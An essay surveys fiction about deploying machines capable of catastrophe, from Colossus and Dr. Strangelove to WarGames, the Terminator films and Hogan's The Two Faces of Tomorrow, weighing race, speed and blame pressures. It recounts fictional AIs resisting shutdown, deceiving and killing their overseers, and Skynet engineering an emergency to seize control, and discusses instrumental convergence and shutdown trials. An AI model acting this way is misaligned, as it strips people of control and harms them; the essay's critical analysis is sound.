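# Fiction about AI systems capable of catastrophic harm and the decisions to deploy them

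## What these stories are about, and how a story can count as evidence

For more than a century, writers have imagined machines that could kill on a mass scale, and many of their plots depend on whether people decide, before anything goes wrong, to switch the machine on, release it or rely on it. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a president makes that decision after his government builds a computer to control its nuclear missiles. Charles Forbin, the scientist in charge, has doubts about giving a machine that much power, but the President dismisses them. Kirkus Reviews (1967), reviewing the book when it came out in America, described him as "only too happy" to tell the world that its defence is now "the responsibility of a machine". Nobody can turn Colossus off afterwards, because its builders have sealed it against everyone, including themselves.

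The 1970 film gives the President a longer speech. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta's *Colossus* (2020), a fan's scene-by-scene account, transcribes it. He argues that everyone makes mistakes and that mankind can no longer risk them. The machine, he says, feels no fear, hate or envy and cannot act in a fit of temper. Later, at a party for the project team, he recalls Harry Truman's remark about where the buck stops and announces that "Colossus will now take that buck". He is handing over both the missiles and the burden of deciding about millions of lives.

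### Which stories belong here

A *deployment decision* is the choice to switch on, release, sell or rely on a system, including the choice to let it act without anyone's approval. *Catastrophic harm* means death or lasting damage on the scale of a city, a country or humanity. A program that could black out a whole country for a winter is capable of such harm, but a murderous doll is not. The system only has to be capable of the harm, so a story in which officials refuse to switch it on counts too.

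These definitions exclude much famous science fiction. Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) is about a man who falls in love with his operating system. Other works are about whether a robot should have rights, or begin years into a war between people and machines. Most of the *Terminator* series is about such a war, but its backstory includes Skynet, a defence network that its makers designed to function without any human input, according to a summary by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. The series fits the definitions because someone must have approved that design.

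Such stories go back at least to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life with little thought for what comes next, but he deliberates more when it demands a mate. He agrees and starts work, then begins to fear that the pair would breed a race dangerous to mankind, and tears the unfinished body apart. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) imagines a country that has destroyed its machines for fear of them. Butler wondered, KQED recounts, whether people might evolve to depend on their devices. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", a company makes the decision. The managers of Rossum's Universal Robots sell artificial workers to whoever orders them, governments turn the workers into soldiers, and the robots eventually kill almost everybody.

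Nuclear weapons gave the theme a new setting. Peter George's *Red Alert* (1958), Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's *Fail-Safe* (1962) and Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) concern procedures and devices more than thinking machines, but they explore how much of a launch decision people can safely delegate. In *Colossus*, people delegate the whole decision. Stories in the 2020s returned to companies. In the television series *Next* (2020), a self-improving program escapes from a technology firm. In Jesse Armstrong's film *Mountainhead* (2025), four wealthy technology men stay in a mountain house while AI tools that one of them has just released set off violence around the world.

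### Six pressures and six questions

The President in *Colossus* acts for several distinct reasons, all of which recur often in fiction and in real life.

*Race pressure* is the argument that a rival will deploy first if we do not. An editor acts on it when she prints an unchecked tip because a competing paper has it too. *Speed pressure* is the argument that events move too fast for people to decide. A driver accepts it when he buys a car that brakes by itself. The *unreliable-human argument* is that a machine should act instead of people because people will err, hesitate or disobey. A forgetful household accepts it when it sets up automatic bill payments.

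*Emergency pressure* is the argument that a present crisis leaves no time for the usual checks. When water is coming through the ceiling, people hire the first plumber who answers, before checking his licence. Emergency pressure is easy to confuse with speed pressure, but it passes with the crisis, whereas speed pressure lasts because missiles will fly just as fast next year. *Sunk-cost pressure* is the reluctance to abandon a project after spending money, time and reputation on it, as when a family pays for one more repair on an old car because it paid for the last one. *Relief from blame* is the appeal, for a decision-maker, of no longer having to make or answer for a terrible choice. A manager who must dismiss thirty people may be glad to use a scoring sheet to select them.

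Some pressures to deploy a system are also good reasons to do so. Automatic brakes do prevent crashes, and rivals do sometimes act first. Sunk cost and relief from blame are harder to defend, since neither past spending nor a leader's peace of mind affects whether a system is safe. People seldom admit to these two motives, and official papers probably understate them. A novelist can show a president thinking this way, or have him blurt it out at a party, which is one reason to take the fiction seriously on these points.

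Six questions make it possible to lay a novel beside an air force's purchase or a company's product launch.

1. What can the system do? A machine that advises a general and a machine that fires the missiles call for different degrees of caution.
2. Who wants it used, and why? The pressures belong here.
3. Who objects, and does the objector have any power to stop it? Forbin has doubts and no veto.
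4. What test or check exists? Trials beforehand count, and so does a *human in the loop*, an arrangement in which a person must approve an action before the system takes it.
5. Can anyone undo the decision?
6. Who answers for the result? An *overseer* is anyone with a duty to supervise the system or the decision: a designer, operator, officer, executive, board member or official. Where many of them contributed to an outcome, it becomes difficult to hold any one of them responsible, a difficulty that political theorists call the *problem of many hands*.

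### What a story can show

A novelist can lead the reader from a confident government to a helpless one by steps the reader will accept. This does not prove that a president would give up control of his missiles, but it shows that the chain of choices is conceivable. Anyone who says no government could be so foolish then has to say which step is impossible. That is a modest result, but planners who have never pictured such a chain may need it.

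Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar, and Claire Craig, a former director of the UK Government Office for Science, think stories can do more. Their book *Storylistening* (2022) describes four uses of stories in public reasoning. Stories offer points of view that change how people frame a question, help form the identity of groups, including AI researchers, and widen the range of futures people consider. They also work as models, the use that matters most for the deployment decision. A model represents some parts of the world and leaves out the rest. Jane Austen's novels show the rules of middle-class social life in her England but leave out the war. The film *Contagion* (2011) served as a model for Matt Hancock, the British health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, and helped him see the importance of an early vaccine strategy.

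Dillon and Craig add the condition that someone must check whether a particular detail in a story generalizes, because in many stories it does not. One fictional president's relief is informative if leaders in general are prone to such relief, and the novel alone cannot establish whether they are.

Fiction is better evidence about the time that produced it than about computers. A screenwriter in 1970 expected an audience to believe in a president who praised a machine for having no emotions. This suggests which arguments for automation sounded respectable then, and how a politician might have phrased them.

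*Reasoning Through Narrative* (Flowerree, 2024) offers an account of how people reason from invented cases to real ones. It starts from a discouraged graduate student whose adviser tells him the legend of St George and says that his dissertation is the dragon. The student concludes that he must not give up, but not that he needs armour. On this account, a story guides reasoning by shaping a person's sense of what is possible, plausible, permitted or required, and it is neither true nor false until somebody applies it to something. It is then reliable for that person if the conclusions it leads him to, across the situations where he uses it, are mostly accurate. By this standard, *Colossus* is reliable if people who use it to think about real deployments mostly judge them accurately, even though its machine never existed.

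One difficulty is that a single plot can support several lessons. The blog Sci-Fi Film Fiesta takes the film of *Colossus* as a warning to build in safeguards so that people can override the machine. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* draws the broader moral that it is better to stay human and idiotic, even at the risk of nuclear war, than to surrender autonomy to machines. An essay hosted by the University of Southern California, *Colossus: The Forbin Project (1970)*, judges the film's critique too obvious and implausible to have much effect, calls the President "bizarrely complacent", and remarks that the scientists largely escape blame. The film does not settle which lesson is right, but an engineer who accepted the blog's lesson could go on building, with an off switch, while one who accepted the encyclopedia's could not.

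### What a story cannot show

Even a careful story contains no information about how often such things happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made this point in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. A storyteller has to pick one outcome, down to the colour of the earrings, and so cannot spread probability over many outcomes as a forecaster does. To illustrate a story written like a forecast, Yudkowsky wrote a deliberately unreadable mock adventure whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

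Each added detail also makes a story less probable. If a plot depends on five steps, and each has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole sequence has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3 per cent. A vivid film makes the sequence feel like a single event. Yudkowsky explains this in terms of bits, where one bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. He treats a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition. Singling it out as worth discussing takes about 98 bits of evidence, and making it nearly certain takes only a handful more. Someone who opens a conversation by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has not supplied those first 98 bits. In his view, viewers treat the film as a historical case, as if the war had happened on another planet, even though they do not believe it.

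The same arithmetic allows a partial defence of fiction, because a plot with a probability of 3 per cent may still contain one step that is common in real life. For example, leaders might often yield to race pressure even if no computer ever takes over the world. So it makes sense to test each step separately and to expect very little of the plot as a whole.

A selection problem makes it hard to treat these stories as evidence. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) called it good-story bias: if films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overrate the scenarios that make good stories. His example of a neglected scenario is the sudden extinction of humankind, without warning and with no heroes, which nobody would enjoy watching. The bias also affects stories about deployment decisions, because a writer needs the machine to go wrong. A system that works as intended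 for thirty years doesn't provide a plot, and neither does a committee that reads the test results and votes against deployment.

Suppose a hundred organisations deploy dangerous systems under race pressure, and five of the deployments end in disaster. Novelists write about all five, and about one of the ninety-five that went well. A reader who knew only those six novels would put the rate of disaster at 83 per cent, when the true rate was 5 per cent. The reader also couldn't tell whether race pressure made any difference without comparing these organisations with ones that had no rival. Real novels are even weaker evidence, because novelists can make up their cases.

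This does not mean the dangers are small. Bostrom's correction shifts belief from dramatic scenarios to dull ones, and he thought it might raise the estimate of total risk. Nor does a silly plot show that warnings about AI are wrong. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a think-tank report for policymakers, complained that critics of these warnings kept attacking the plots of films, and sometimes attributed those plots to researchers who had gone out of their way to reject them. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, although Eden notes that a body generates about as much as a potato. That is a fair objection to the film, but it does not address the argument Eden thought serious, that a powerful system could do great damage through indifference to people, without malice.

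### Evidence from outside the stories

Different claims about these stories need different evidence. To test whether writers usually blame the machine, or usually blame the company, someone has to count a large number of works; a few famous films are not enough. A claim that a film changed a policy needs memoranda, testimony or interviews showing that the people who decided had seen the film. To find out whether such stories make audiences more fearful or more careful, researchers can show them to some people and not to others, and compare the two groups. Researchers can also place current AI systems in simulated crises and observe choices that novelists once had to imagine.

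*From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence* (Dillon, Craig and Tasker, 2026) distinguishes telling a story to persuade from studying one to learn. This distinction matters especially for *scenario fiction*, which researchers or planners write to make a forecast or a warning concrete. They may know far more than a screenwriter, but they also have to choose one possible future, and they often want the reader to act on it.

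The pressures themselves are best tested against real decisions by armed forces and companies, as long as the sample includes systems that worked and proposals that someone turned down. That sample is hard to assemble because governments classify their decisions, companies choose what to publish, and archives, like novels, may leave out projects that officials quietly refused.

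## Stories in which governments give machines control of nuclear weapons

### The doomsday machine

The machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is the least intelligent in these stories and the most destructive. The Soviet Union has buried enormous hydrogen bombs and wired them to computers that will explode them all under fixed circumstances, including a nuclear attack on the country and any attempt to disarm the device. The fallout would circle the earth for ninety-three years and kill every person and animal on it.

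In *Dr. Strangelove*, by Kubrick, Southern and George, the Soviet ambassador explains why his government built the doomsday machine. It could no longer pay for the arms race and the space race while its people grumbled for nylons and washing machines, and the device cost a small fraction of one year's defence spending. Some officials in Moscow fought the plan, but the government went ahead because it heard that the Americans were working on something similar and feared a "doomsday gap". The American president, Merkin Muffley, protests that he never approved any such thing, and the ambassador replies that the source was the *New York Times*. Dr Strangelove, Muffley's director of weapons research, had commissioned a study of the idea from the "Bland corporation", a joke about the RAND Corporation, but had rejected it as impractical. Fear of falling behind therefore decided the matter, although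 the Americans were not building such a device.

In *Dr. Strangelove*, President Muffley cannot see why anyone would make the Soviet doomsday machine impossible to switch off. Strangelove tells him that this is the whole idea. Deterrence, he says, is "the art of producing in the mind of the enemy" the fear to attack. A human leader may die in the first strike, lose his nerve, or decide that revenge is pointless once his own country is gone, and an enemy might attack in the hope of one of these. An automatic process that "rules out human meddling" removes that hope. But Strangelove then shouts at the Soviet ambassador that the point is lost "if you keep it a secret". The Soviet premier, who loves surprises, had planned to announce the machine on Monday but switched it on first, so for some days the world has faced its danger without any deterrent effect.

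President Muffley has forgotten that he made a similar decision. After a senator complained that the American deterrent lacked credibility, he approved Plan R, under which a junior commander may order a nuclear strike if an attack has knocked out Washington. General Turgidson reminds him that it was meant as "a sort of retaliatory safeguard". General Ripper, who believes that fluoridated water is a communist plot, uses the plan to send thirty-four bombers into Russia. Plan R also makes the bombers' radios ignore any message without a secret three-letter prefix, which stops the enemy from faking a recall but also stops the President from ordering one. The Air Force begins transmitting every possible prefix, but this will take two and a half days, and the bombers will enter Russian radar cover in eighteen minutes.

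In *Dr. Strangelove*, an officer works out the recall code in time to turn back almost all of the bombers. One damaged bomber has lost its radio and can't receive the code. President Muffley tells the Soviet premier where it is heading so that the Soviets can shoot it down, but the plane is leaking fuel and its crew pick a nearer target. Their bomb sets off the Soviet doomsday machine, which its builders designed to go off automatically after a nuclear attack.

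*Dr. Strangelove* can be cited both for and against taking people out of launch decisions. The man who starts the war had passed what President Muffley calls the "human reliability tests", and General Turgidson admits that "the human element seems to have failed us here". But people on both sides then try to stop the attack, and two devices their own governments approved, the bomber's radio and the doomsday machine, prevent them. Nobody is held responsible, and as the end of life on the surface approaches, the men in the war room discuss which of them will shelter in mines, while Turgidson warns against a "mine shaft gap" with the Soviets.

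### Colossus, one step at a time

*Colossus* contains more separate decisions than any other story of this kind, and the 1966 novel and the 1970 film have different people make some of them.

In the novel, the government, a union of the United States and Canada, has spent ten years planning and building its computer. SFFWorld's review *Colossus by D. F. Jones* (2015) lists what the government hopes for: decisions in real time, based on fuller information than any person could absorb, and a smaller army, which would leave more money for welfare. The President adds a better argument in his announcement. Probe/Search, a fan blog that compares the book with the film, quotes him citing the philosopher Bertrand Russell's remark that a man may walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes, but nobody should expect him to do it for two hundred years.

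Russell is right that a small risk accumulates over time. If human control of nuclear weapons carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance over two hundred years is about 87 per cent. The President concludes that a machine should control the weapons instead. But a machine with the same yearly chance of a fatal error would be just as dangerous, and nobody could have measured that chance for Colossus, because it had never been in charge of anything. The Americans in the film give this authority to a single machine even though, according to the commentary site Defense.info, they are worried about entrusting so much of it to a single human being.

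The makers then seal the machine off from human interference. *Overview — Colossus* (2019), from the film technology blog Sci-fi Interfaces, describes how Forbin switches the system on alone inside a complex the size of a hill. He then leaves and joins the President before the press, where he calls it "self-sufficient, self-protected, self-generated" and promises that no human being can touch it. In the novel, the builders leave out safeguards because these would make Colossus vulnerable, a reason that SFFWorld finds "plausible, but not great". The reason has some merit because a spy or a blackmailer could use any switch that a president could use, and an enemy who knew of the switch might attack in the hope of reaching it.

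Forbin's doubts come earlier in the novel than in the film. Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, reports that in the novel Forbin has misgivings about what the machine might do before it is activated, while the President is eager. When a worried colleague suggests banning scientists from reading *Frankenstein*, Forbin answers that non-scientists ought to be made to read it. In the film's version of the line, it is scientists who should read the book, and Sci-Fi Film Fiesta's account places the line after Colossus has taken command. The film's Forbin begins as a confident man who assures reporters that his machine cannot start a thought of its own, and almost no one objects until it is too late.

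The President shows no doubts in either version. He is glad to be rid of the decision, and in the film he is almost open about his relief at escaping blame when he makes his remark about the buck.

Colossus almost immediately reports that the Soviet Union is about to activate Guardian, a computer of the same kind. Each government has made the same irreversible choice without knowing about the other's. The director of the CIA admits that his agency had seen signs of a large defence project but didn't know what it was. American officials had believed they were years ahead, and Sci-Fi Film Fiesta notes that one of them had thought of this as "the race we won hands down". They console themselves that nobody can deny they got there first.

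Colossus then asks for a line to Guardian, which requires a second deployment decision. This one is harder to excuse than the first because there are now warning signs: nobody programmed the machine to make such a request, it phrases the request as an order, and its computing power has grown about two-hundredfold since activation. The President agrees anyway, because he hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do and has been assured that technicians can keep secrets from passing down the line. Accounts of the novel differ over Forbin's role. In Probe/Search's account, he quarrels so badly with the President over the link that the President plans to dismiss him, while in other summaries he accepts the request as part of the machine's defence work. In the film, the two computers start with the multiplication table and within hours are using a language that no person can read.

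According to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, strategists who fear a leak of secrets then press the President to cut the line, and Washington and Moscow cut it together. Someone in the control room argues that the machines must learn who is master, and that standing firm will be far harder later if they give way now. The argument treats the machines like disobedient children, although they control missiles. Colossus fires at an oil complex in Siberia, and Guardian fires at an air base in Texas. The Americans restore their end of the link, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas. The Soviet technicians do not reconnect in time, and Colossus's missile destroys the complex and the town beside it.

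Both governments lie about the first disaster. Moscow blames a meteorite, and the President announces that Colossus intercepted a stray test missile, so the public hears of the disaster as a success for the machine. This is where the film shows most clearly that nobody can be held responsible, because only a small circle of people knows there is anything to answer for.

The officials now try to take back control. Forbin sees no hope in sabotage, since his team spent eleven thousand man-years making Colossus impenetrable. They try to overload it by hiding a trap in a routine test program, but Colossus detects it and has the programmers shot. They also begin replacing the missiles' triggers with dummies during servicing. At first they expect this to take three years, during which they must fool a machine that, as someone points out, was built to get smarter every day. In the film, they discuss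 the plan in a White House room full of telephones that Colossus can access. Probe/Search prefers the novel, where the plotters use couriers. The plan still fails, and in the novel, Dellinger reports, the punishment includes the destruction of Los Angeles.

Colossus finally addresses the world. "The object in constructing me was to prevent war," it says. "This object is attained." It orders the construction of a larger successor, on the Isle of Wight in the novel and on Crete in the film, where half a million people will have to move. It tells Forbin that he will come to love it. Forbin answers "Never!" in the film, and the novel ends with "Never?"

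In Jones's sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later, rebels disable the computer with instructions radioed from Mars. They then discover that it had foreseen a threat from the Martians and had been preparing to meet it, and that Earth now has no defence. The Martian plot is far-fetched, but it raises a serious problem that the film leaves out. A society that has relied on a system for long enough may lose the ability to do without it, which makes even a working off switch dangerous to use.

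### WarGames and the crews who did not turn the key

In *Dr. Strangelove*, a bomber crewman wonders whether the attack order is a loyalty test to see who would actually go. John Badham's *WarGames* (1983), which Ronald Reagan watched soon after its release, opens with such a test. Two Air Force officers in an underground launch centre receive what looks like a genuine order to fire, and the commander wants to telephone for confirmation. According to Classici Stranieri's *WarGames*, his deputy draws a gun to make him comply, but the commander still does not turn his key. That account and Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007) both report that 22 per cent of the crews in the exercise failed to launch.

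John McKittrick, a computer engineer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, presents this figure to Washington's representatives as proof that the crews are a weak point. After a surprise attack, a president would have only minutes to decide. McKittrick argues that computers should then carry out the president's order, because some of the people in the silos will not. He would leave the choice of war or peace to the President and automate only obedience, which sounds much more modest than automating the decision. His case combines the unreliable-human argument with speed pressure, and unlike the President in *Colossus*, he has data.

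His data are weaker than they look. No attack was in progress during the test, so the crews who refused to launch were right. The test also did not distinguish officers who wanted to check the order from those who would never launch. Even so, 78 per cent of the crews turned their keys. Suppose a surprise attack destroyed 900 of a thousand missiles. If crews fired 78 of the remaining hundred, the attacker could still lose 78 cities. It is hard to imagine a government that would risk losing 78 cities but not a hundred.

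General Beringer, NORAD's commander, objects and loses the argument. His character was modeled on General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD when the screenwriters, Walter Parkes and Lawrence Lasker, toured it. They recall in MEL Magazine that Hartinger embraced their story at once and loved its message, "don't get humans out of the loop".

So a computer, the WOPR, replaces the crews. David Lightman, a schoolboy looking for unreleased computer games, accidentally dials into it and starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer keeps playing after he hangs up and displays nonexistent Soviet missiles on NORAD's screens. When David reconnects and types "Is this a game or is it real?", it replies "What's the difference?", according to Movie Mistakes.

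Stephen Falken, who wrote the program, could have told McKittrick that this might happen, but he has left the project and is living under another name. He designed the program to fight simulated wars so that it could learn from mistakes that people could not risk making, but he never managed to teach it that some games are not worth playing. His objection goes deeper than General Beringer's distrust of all machines because he knows of a specific lesson that this one has failed to learn. But he has no more power over the decision than Forbin had, because he left years before anybody made it.

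Brought back to NORAD, Falken persuades Beringer to hold his fire until a Soviet warhead lands. None does, so human hesitation, the fault that McKittrick set out to remove, prevents the war. The WOPR then tries to launch the missiles by itself, and the silos no longer have crews who might refuse. It begins working out the ten-character launch code, which is all that remains of the President's authority over a launch, one character at a time. Nobody dares to disconnect the WOPR, because the missiles are set to fire if it goes silent, on the assumption that an enemy has destroyed NORAD.

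The film ends happily. Falken and David set the machine to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that neither side can win. It applies the lesson to every nuclear war scenario it knows, finds no winner, and gives up control of the missiles. This ending is the least useful part of the film to a planner, because the world survives through a computer learning the right thing with seconds to spare, which no official had arranged.

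### Two ways to switch on Skynet

In *Terminator 2* (1991), directed by James Cameron, a machine from the future briefly explains how Skynet is activated. Cyberdyne, where the engineer Miles Dyson is designing a new kind of processor, becomes the main supplier of military computers. The Air Force fits them to its stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and with a perfect record. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, and in August 1997 the system takes over all strategic defence decisions from humans. It learns at a rapidly increasing rate and becomes conscious twenty-five days later. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

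In *Terminator 2*, a successful trial persuades Congress, with no arms race or crisis forcing the decision. John Connor, the boy hearing this account, even asks why Skynet would attack Russia when the Russians are now friends. Because Congress relies on a trial, its decision is in that respect the most respectable in these stories. Its mistake is that the trial tested the wrong task. Flying a bomber to a target chosen by someone else is different from deciding whether a war has begun, and a perfect record at the first is little evidence of competence at the second.

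Jonathan Mostow's *Terminator 3* (2003) retells the decision to deploy Skynet with a different person making it. Robert Brewster, an Air Force general, runs the research division that built Skynet. He has not connected it to the nation's defences because he doubts that it is ready and would rather keep people in the loop. When a computer virus spreads through civilian and military networks and nobody can stop it, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff telephones Brewster and asks him to use Skynet to find and destroy it. Brewster warns him that this would put the whole military under Skynet's control. The chairman asks whether Brewster would still control Skynet and, when Brewster says yes, tells him to go ahead.

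Brewster gives the command himself, unaware that the virus is Skynet. Skynet caused the emergency that justified removing the last barrier holding it back, and the general had no way of knowing that in the few minutes he had. He had listed the dangers accurately a moment earlier, but when a superior in a hurry asked him a simple question, he answered "yes", a fatal assurance that nobody had tested. By the end of the film it is clear that cutting the power would not have helped, since Skynet is software running on countless ordinary computers and has no central machine to destroy.

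### What decides each case

| Story | What settles the decision | Who objects | Why nobody can go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dr. Strangelove* | Race pressure, helped by low cost | Some Soviet officials | The device explodes if anyone tries to disarm it |
| *Colossus* | The unreliable-human argument, with relief from blame | Forbin, in the novel | The builders sealed the site and left out a switch |
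| *WarGames* | The unreliable-human argument and speed pressure | General Beringer | The crews have gone, and disconnecting the computer fires the missiles |
| *Terminator 2* | A perfect record at an easier task | Nobody mentioned | The attempt to switch Skynet off provokes the attack |
| *Terminator 3* | Emergency pressure | General Brewster, who then gives the command | Skynet has spread beyond any one machine |

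Few of these people are reckless. Muffley refuses to strike first even when Turgidson tells him that it would save a hundred and thirty million American lives. McKittrick is responding to a measured failure, and Brewster has resisted deploying his own product. Even the President in *Colossus*, the most foolish of them, is trying to prevent an accidental war. The arguments they accept would be taken seriously in most defence ministries. Ripper is mad, but he deploys nothing himself and only exploits a procedure that sane people approved.

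They also share an error. Each compares the new system with the worst thing about the old one (a crew that won't fire, a leader who loses his temper, a virus nobody can stop) and leaves out what the old one did well. The crews in *WarGames* who might refuse a real order were also a defence against false ones, but McKittrick's figure included only their failures.

In all of these stories, people could have survived the machine's mistake or treachery if someone had been able to reverse the decision. In three of them, the builders deliberately made this impossible, for a stated reason. The doomsday machine explodes when touched so that an enemy cannot disable it. Colossus has no switch so that a saboteur cannot use one. The missiles in *WarGames* fire when the computer stops communicating so that an enemy gains nothing by destroying it.

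In all five stories, nobody can reverse the decision, but this is no evidence that governments tend to build systems this way, because the plots depend on it. *Dr. Strangelove* would have little plot if the President could telephone the bombers, and *Fail-Safe* similarly needs its crews to be under orders to ignore a recall by voice. The reason the characters give for these systems was not invented for the screen, though, and can be applied to real cases. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system for passing on a launch order after an attack had killed its leaders.

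### When an irrevocable commitment deters

Nuclear strategists had a simple illustration of Strangelove's argument. Two young men drive towards each other at speed, and the first to swerve loses. One of them tears off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window. He wins by giving up his ability to swerve, because the other driver then has to.

In a game of chicken, a driver can throw away his steering wheel to force the other driver to swerve, but this works only if the other driver sees him do it. Otherwise, he has gained nothing and can no longer save himself. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets are in this position after they switch on the doomsday machine, because they plan to wait until Monday's Party Congress to announce it. The tactic also fails if both drivers use it at once. Something close to this happens in the film, where the Americans cannot call back Plan R and the Soviets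 cannot turn off the doomsday machine. Either commitment might have been survivable if the other side had still been able to back down.

It is possible to say more exactly what the commitment buys. Let *G* be what an attacker gains if nobody retaliates, *L* what he loses if somebody does, and *q* the chance of retaliation as he sees it. Attacking pays, on average, when

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*, or equivalently when *q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

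If losing his own cities would be ninety-nine times as bad as victory would be good, an attacker will strike only if he puts the probability of retaliation, *q*, below 1 per cent. Raising *q* from 78 per cent to 100, as McKittrick wants to do, doesn't change his decision, because both figures are far above that threshold. An automatic system helps only against an enemy who believes that retaliation is almost out of the question, perhaps because he expects to kill everyone who could order it. That was the worry behind Plan R, and it is reasonable, but it covers a much narrower case than the speeches suggest. A secret device does not change *q*, because the attacker doesn't know about it when he decides.

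The device could also go off by mistake. Suppose that without it there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a deliberate attack, and that it deters every one. If it has the same yearly chance of going off by mistake, catastrophe is as likely as before. The catastrophe would also be worse, because the device would kill everybody, while the war it prevented might not have. The device therefore makes people safer only if an accident is less likely than the attacks it deters.

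No test could establish that a doomsday device will never be triggered by error. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if a system has run for *n* years without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its yearly failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that accidents happen less than once in a thousand years would therefore take three thousand years without one. Simulations are quicker, but they contain only the situations that somebody thought of. In *Dr. Strangelove*, nobody thought of a single bomber with a broken radio and a leaking tank. When that bomber arrives, the device correctly detects a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, but it has no way to take into account that both governments have spent the past hour trying to prevent it. Strangelove considers this exclusion of human meddling the device's great merit. A guarantee against error would also have to cover cases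 like this, where the sensors are right but the conclusion is wrong.

Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist whose work Kubrick drew on, had considered the same machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He acknowledged that it would be frightening and hard to defy, but he rejected it, chiefly because nobody could control it and a failure would kill too many people.

The stories mostly leave out designs that fall between letting a president launch on a whim and sealing a machine inside a mountain where no one can turn it off. An off switch weakens deterrence only if an enemy can seize it, or can frighten or trick someone into using it. A government can make this difficult by requiring several people in different places to act together. It can also put missiles on submarines, which are likely to survive a first strike, so that a president has hours to find out what happened before responding. Colossus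 has submarines under its command, so its builders had much less need for a machine that would respond immediately.

### Machines too clever and too wilful

One complaint about these plots is that no government will ever face a machine like Colossus, which rewrites physics by its first evening and conquers the world soon after. SF Encyclopedia says that it "develops ambitions of its own". The essayist John Menick finds that across the genre the computer first deceives the people around it and then eliminates them. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* adds that the film asserts the machine's intelligence more than it shows it. The first feat its delighted makers report is that it switched to a backup when a satellite lost power, which is ordinary automation. The audience has only Forbin's word for its later discoveries in physics.

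Giving a machine control of nuclear weapons is dangerous in these stories even when the machine has no goals of its own. The President in *Colossus* hands over the missiles before the machine has communicated anything. He is persuaded by an argument about human error, which would be just as tempting if Colossus were an obedient device that wanted nothing. If such a device were sealed inside the mountain and received a single false alarm, it would start a nuclear war that nobody could stop. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* has no mind, and the WOPR in *WarGames* has no ambitions. TV Tropes, a fan encyclopedia, attributes the WOPR's behavior to bad programming and observes that the plot would not have happened if anyone had listened to General Beringer.

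This reply covers the decision to deploy, but not everything that follows. The officials in *Colossus* make sensible plans to regain control of their missiles, which fail because the machine is cleverer than they are. Dummy triggers would probably have fooled a less intelligent computer. So the film is a fair guide to how a government might get into such a position, but its hopelessness about getting out depends on the machine being able to outsmart the officials.

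Colossus's wilfulness is less far-fetched than it seems. Sci-fi Interfaces points out that Forbin's team took no precautions against what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and preventing interference. Colossus's makers gave it the goal of preventing war. People who can disconnect it or disarm its missiles can stop it from achieving that goal, so it has a reason to resist them even without pride or malice. The goal of preventing war does not explain all of Colossus's plans, however. In its broadcast, it also promises to end famine and disease and to extend itself into more machines devoted to knowledge.

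The same reviewer accepts nearly all of this, including the merger of the two computers and the murders, but finds it implausible that the engineers would have made the machine impossible to unplug. He asks who thought that was a good idea. Yet this is the only strange event in the film for which the characters had a strategic argument.

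## Stories in which laboratories and companies test or release a dangerous system

In *Colossus*, nobody tries to switch the machine off until it controls the missiles. In James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), scientists go to a space station to find out in advance whether they could switch such a machine off.

### An accident on the Moon

In Hogan's novel, a computer network called TITAN manages much of the world's work by the middle of the twenty-first century. Its engineers have added HESPER, a set of routines that learn from experience. A survey crew on the Moon asks the network to clear a ridge, expecting it to send earth-moving machines, but the network bombards the ridge with a mass driver, a launcher for throwing minerals into space, and almost kills people. Tani (2015), in *未来の二つの顔*, an essay for a Japanese computing society's magazine, recalls the explanation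 given by Ray Dyer, the chief researcher on HESPER, that any problem is easy to solve without constraints and that one sure way to get rid of a cat's fleas is to throw the cat into an incinerator.

Washington then has to decide what to do about a system that is already in use everywhere. Daily Kos' *About A I where a classic SciFi work might offer some ideas*, a blogger's synopsis, lists the options as removing HESPER, finding something better, or giving up on further AI. Giving up would be a problem because the network's tasks keep getting harder, and Tani adds that many people feel unable to go back to life without HESPER. The pressure to continue comes from this dependence, not from a rival about to deploy first or an incoming missile. Dependence is a better reason to continue than sunk cost, because people would lose benefits they still expect to receive.

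Dyer hopes to solve the problem with a program called FISE, which learns common sense in a simulated world. But a network that learns so much might also develop something like a survival instinct. He cannot recommend installing it until he knows whether people could still control it.

### A trial that begins with the worst case

Baen Books, which reissued the novel, has put online the chapter in which Dyer proposes his trial. He wants to take over one of the giant space stations being built as colonies, with its own towns, farms and factories, and let a system more advanced than TITAN run it. His superior, Hoestler, objects that the system might never develop a survival drive, however long they waited, and that this would not prove TITAN never could. He adds that the planners already assume TITAN could develop one and want to know what it could do then. Dyer replies that they can build the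 drive in from the start and then attack the system themselves.

The planners name the station Janus and the system Spartacus. Under the trial's decision rule, TITAN may go on growing if nothing Spartacus does can prevent people from deactivating it, but the risk is unacceptable if Spartacus devises an "unpullable plug".

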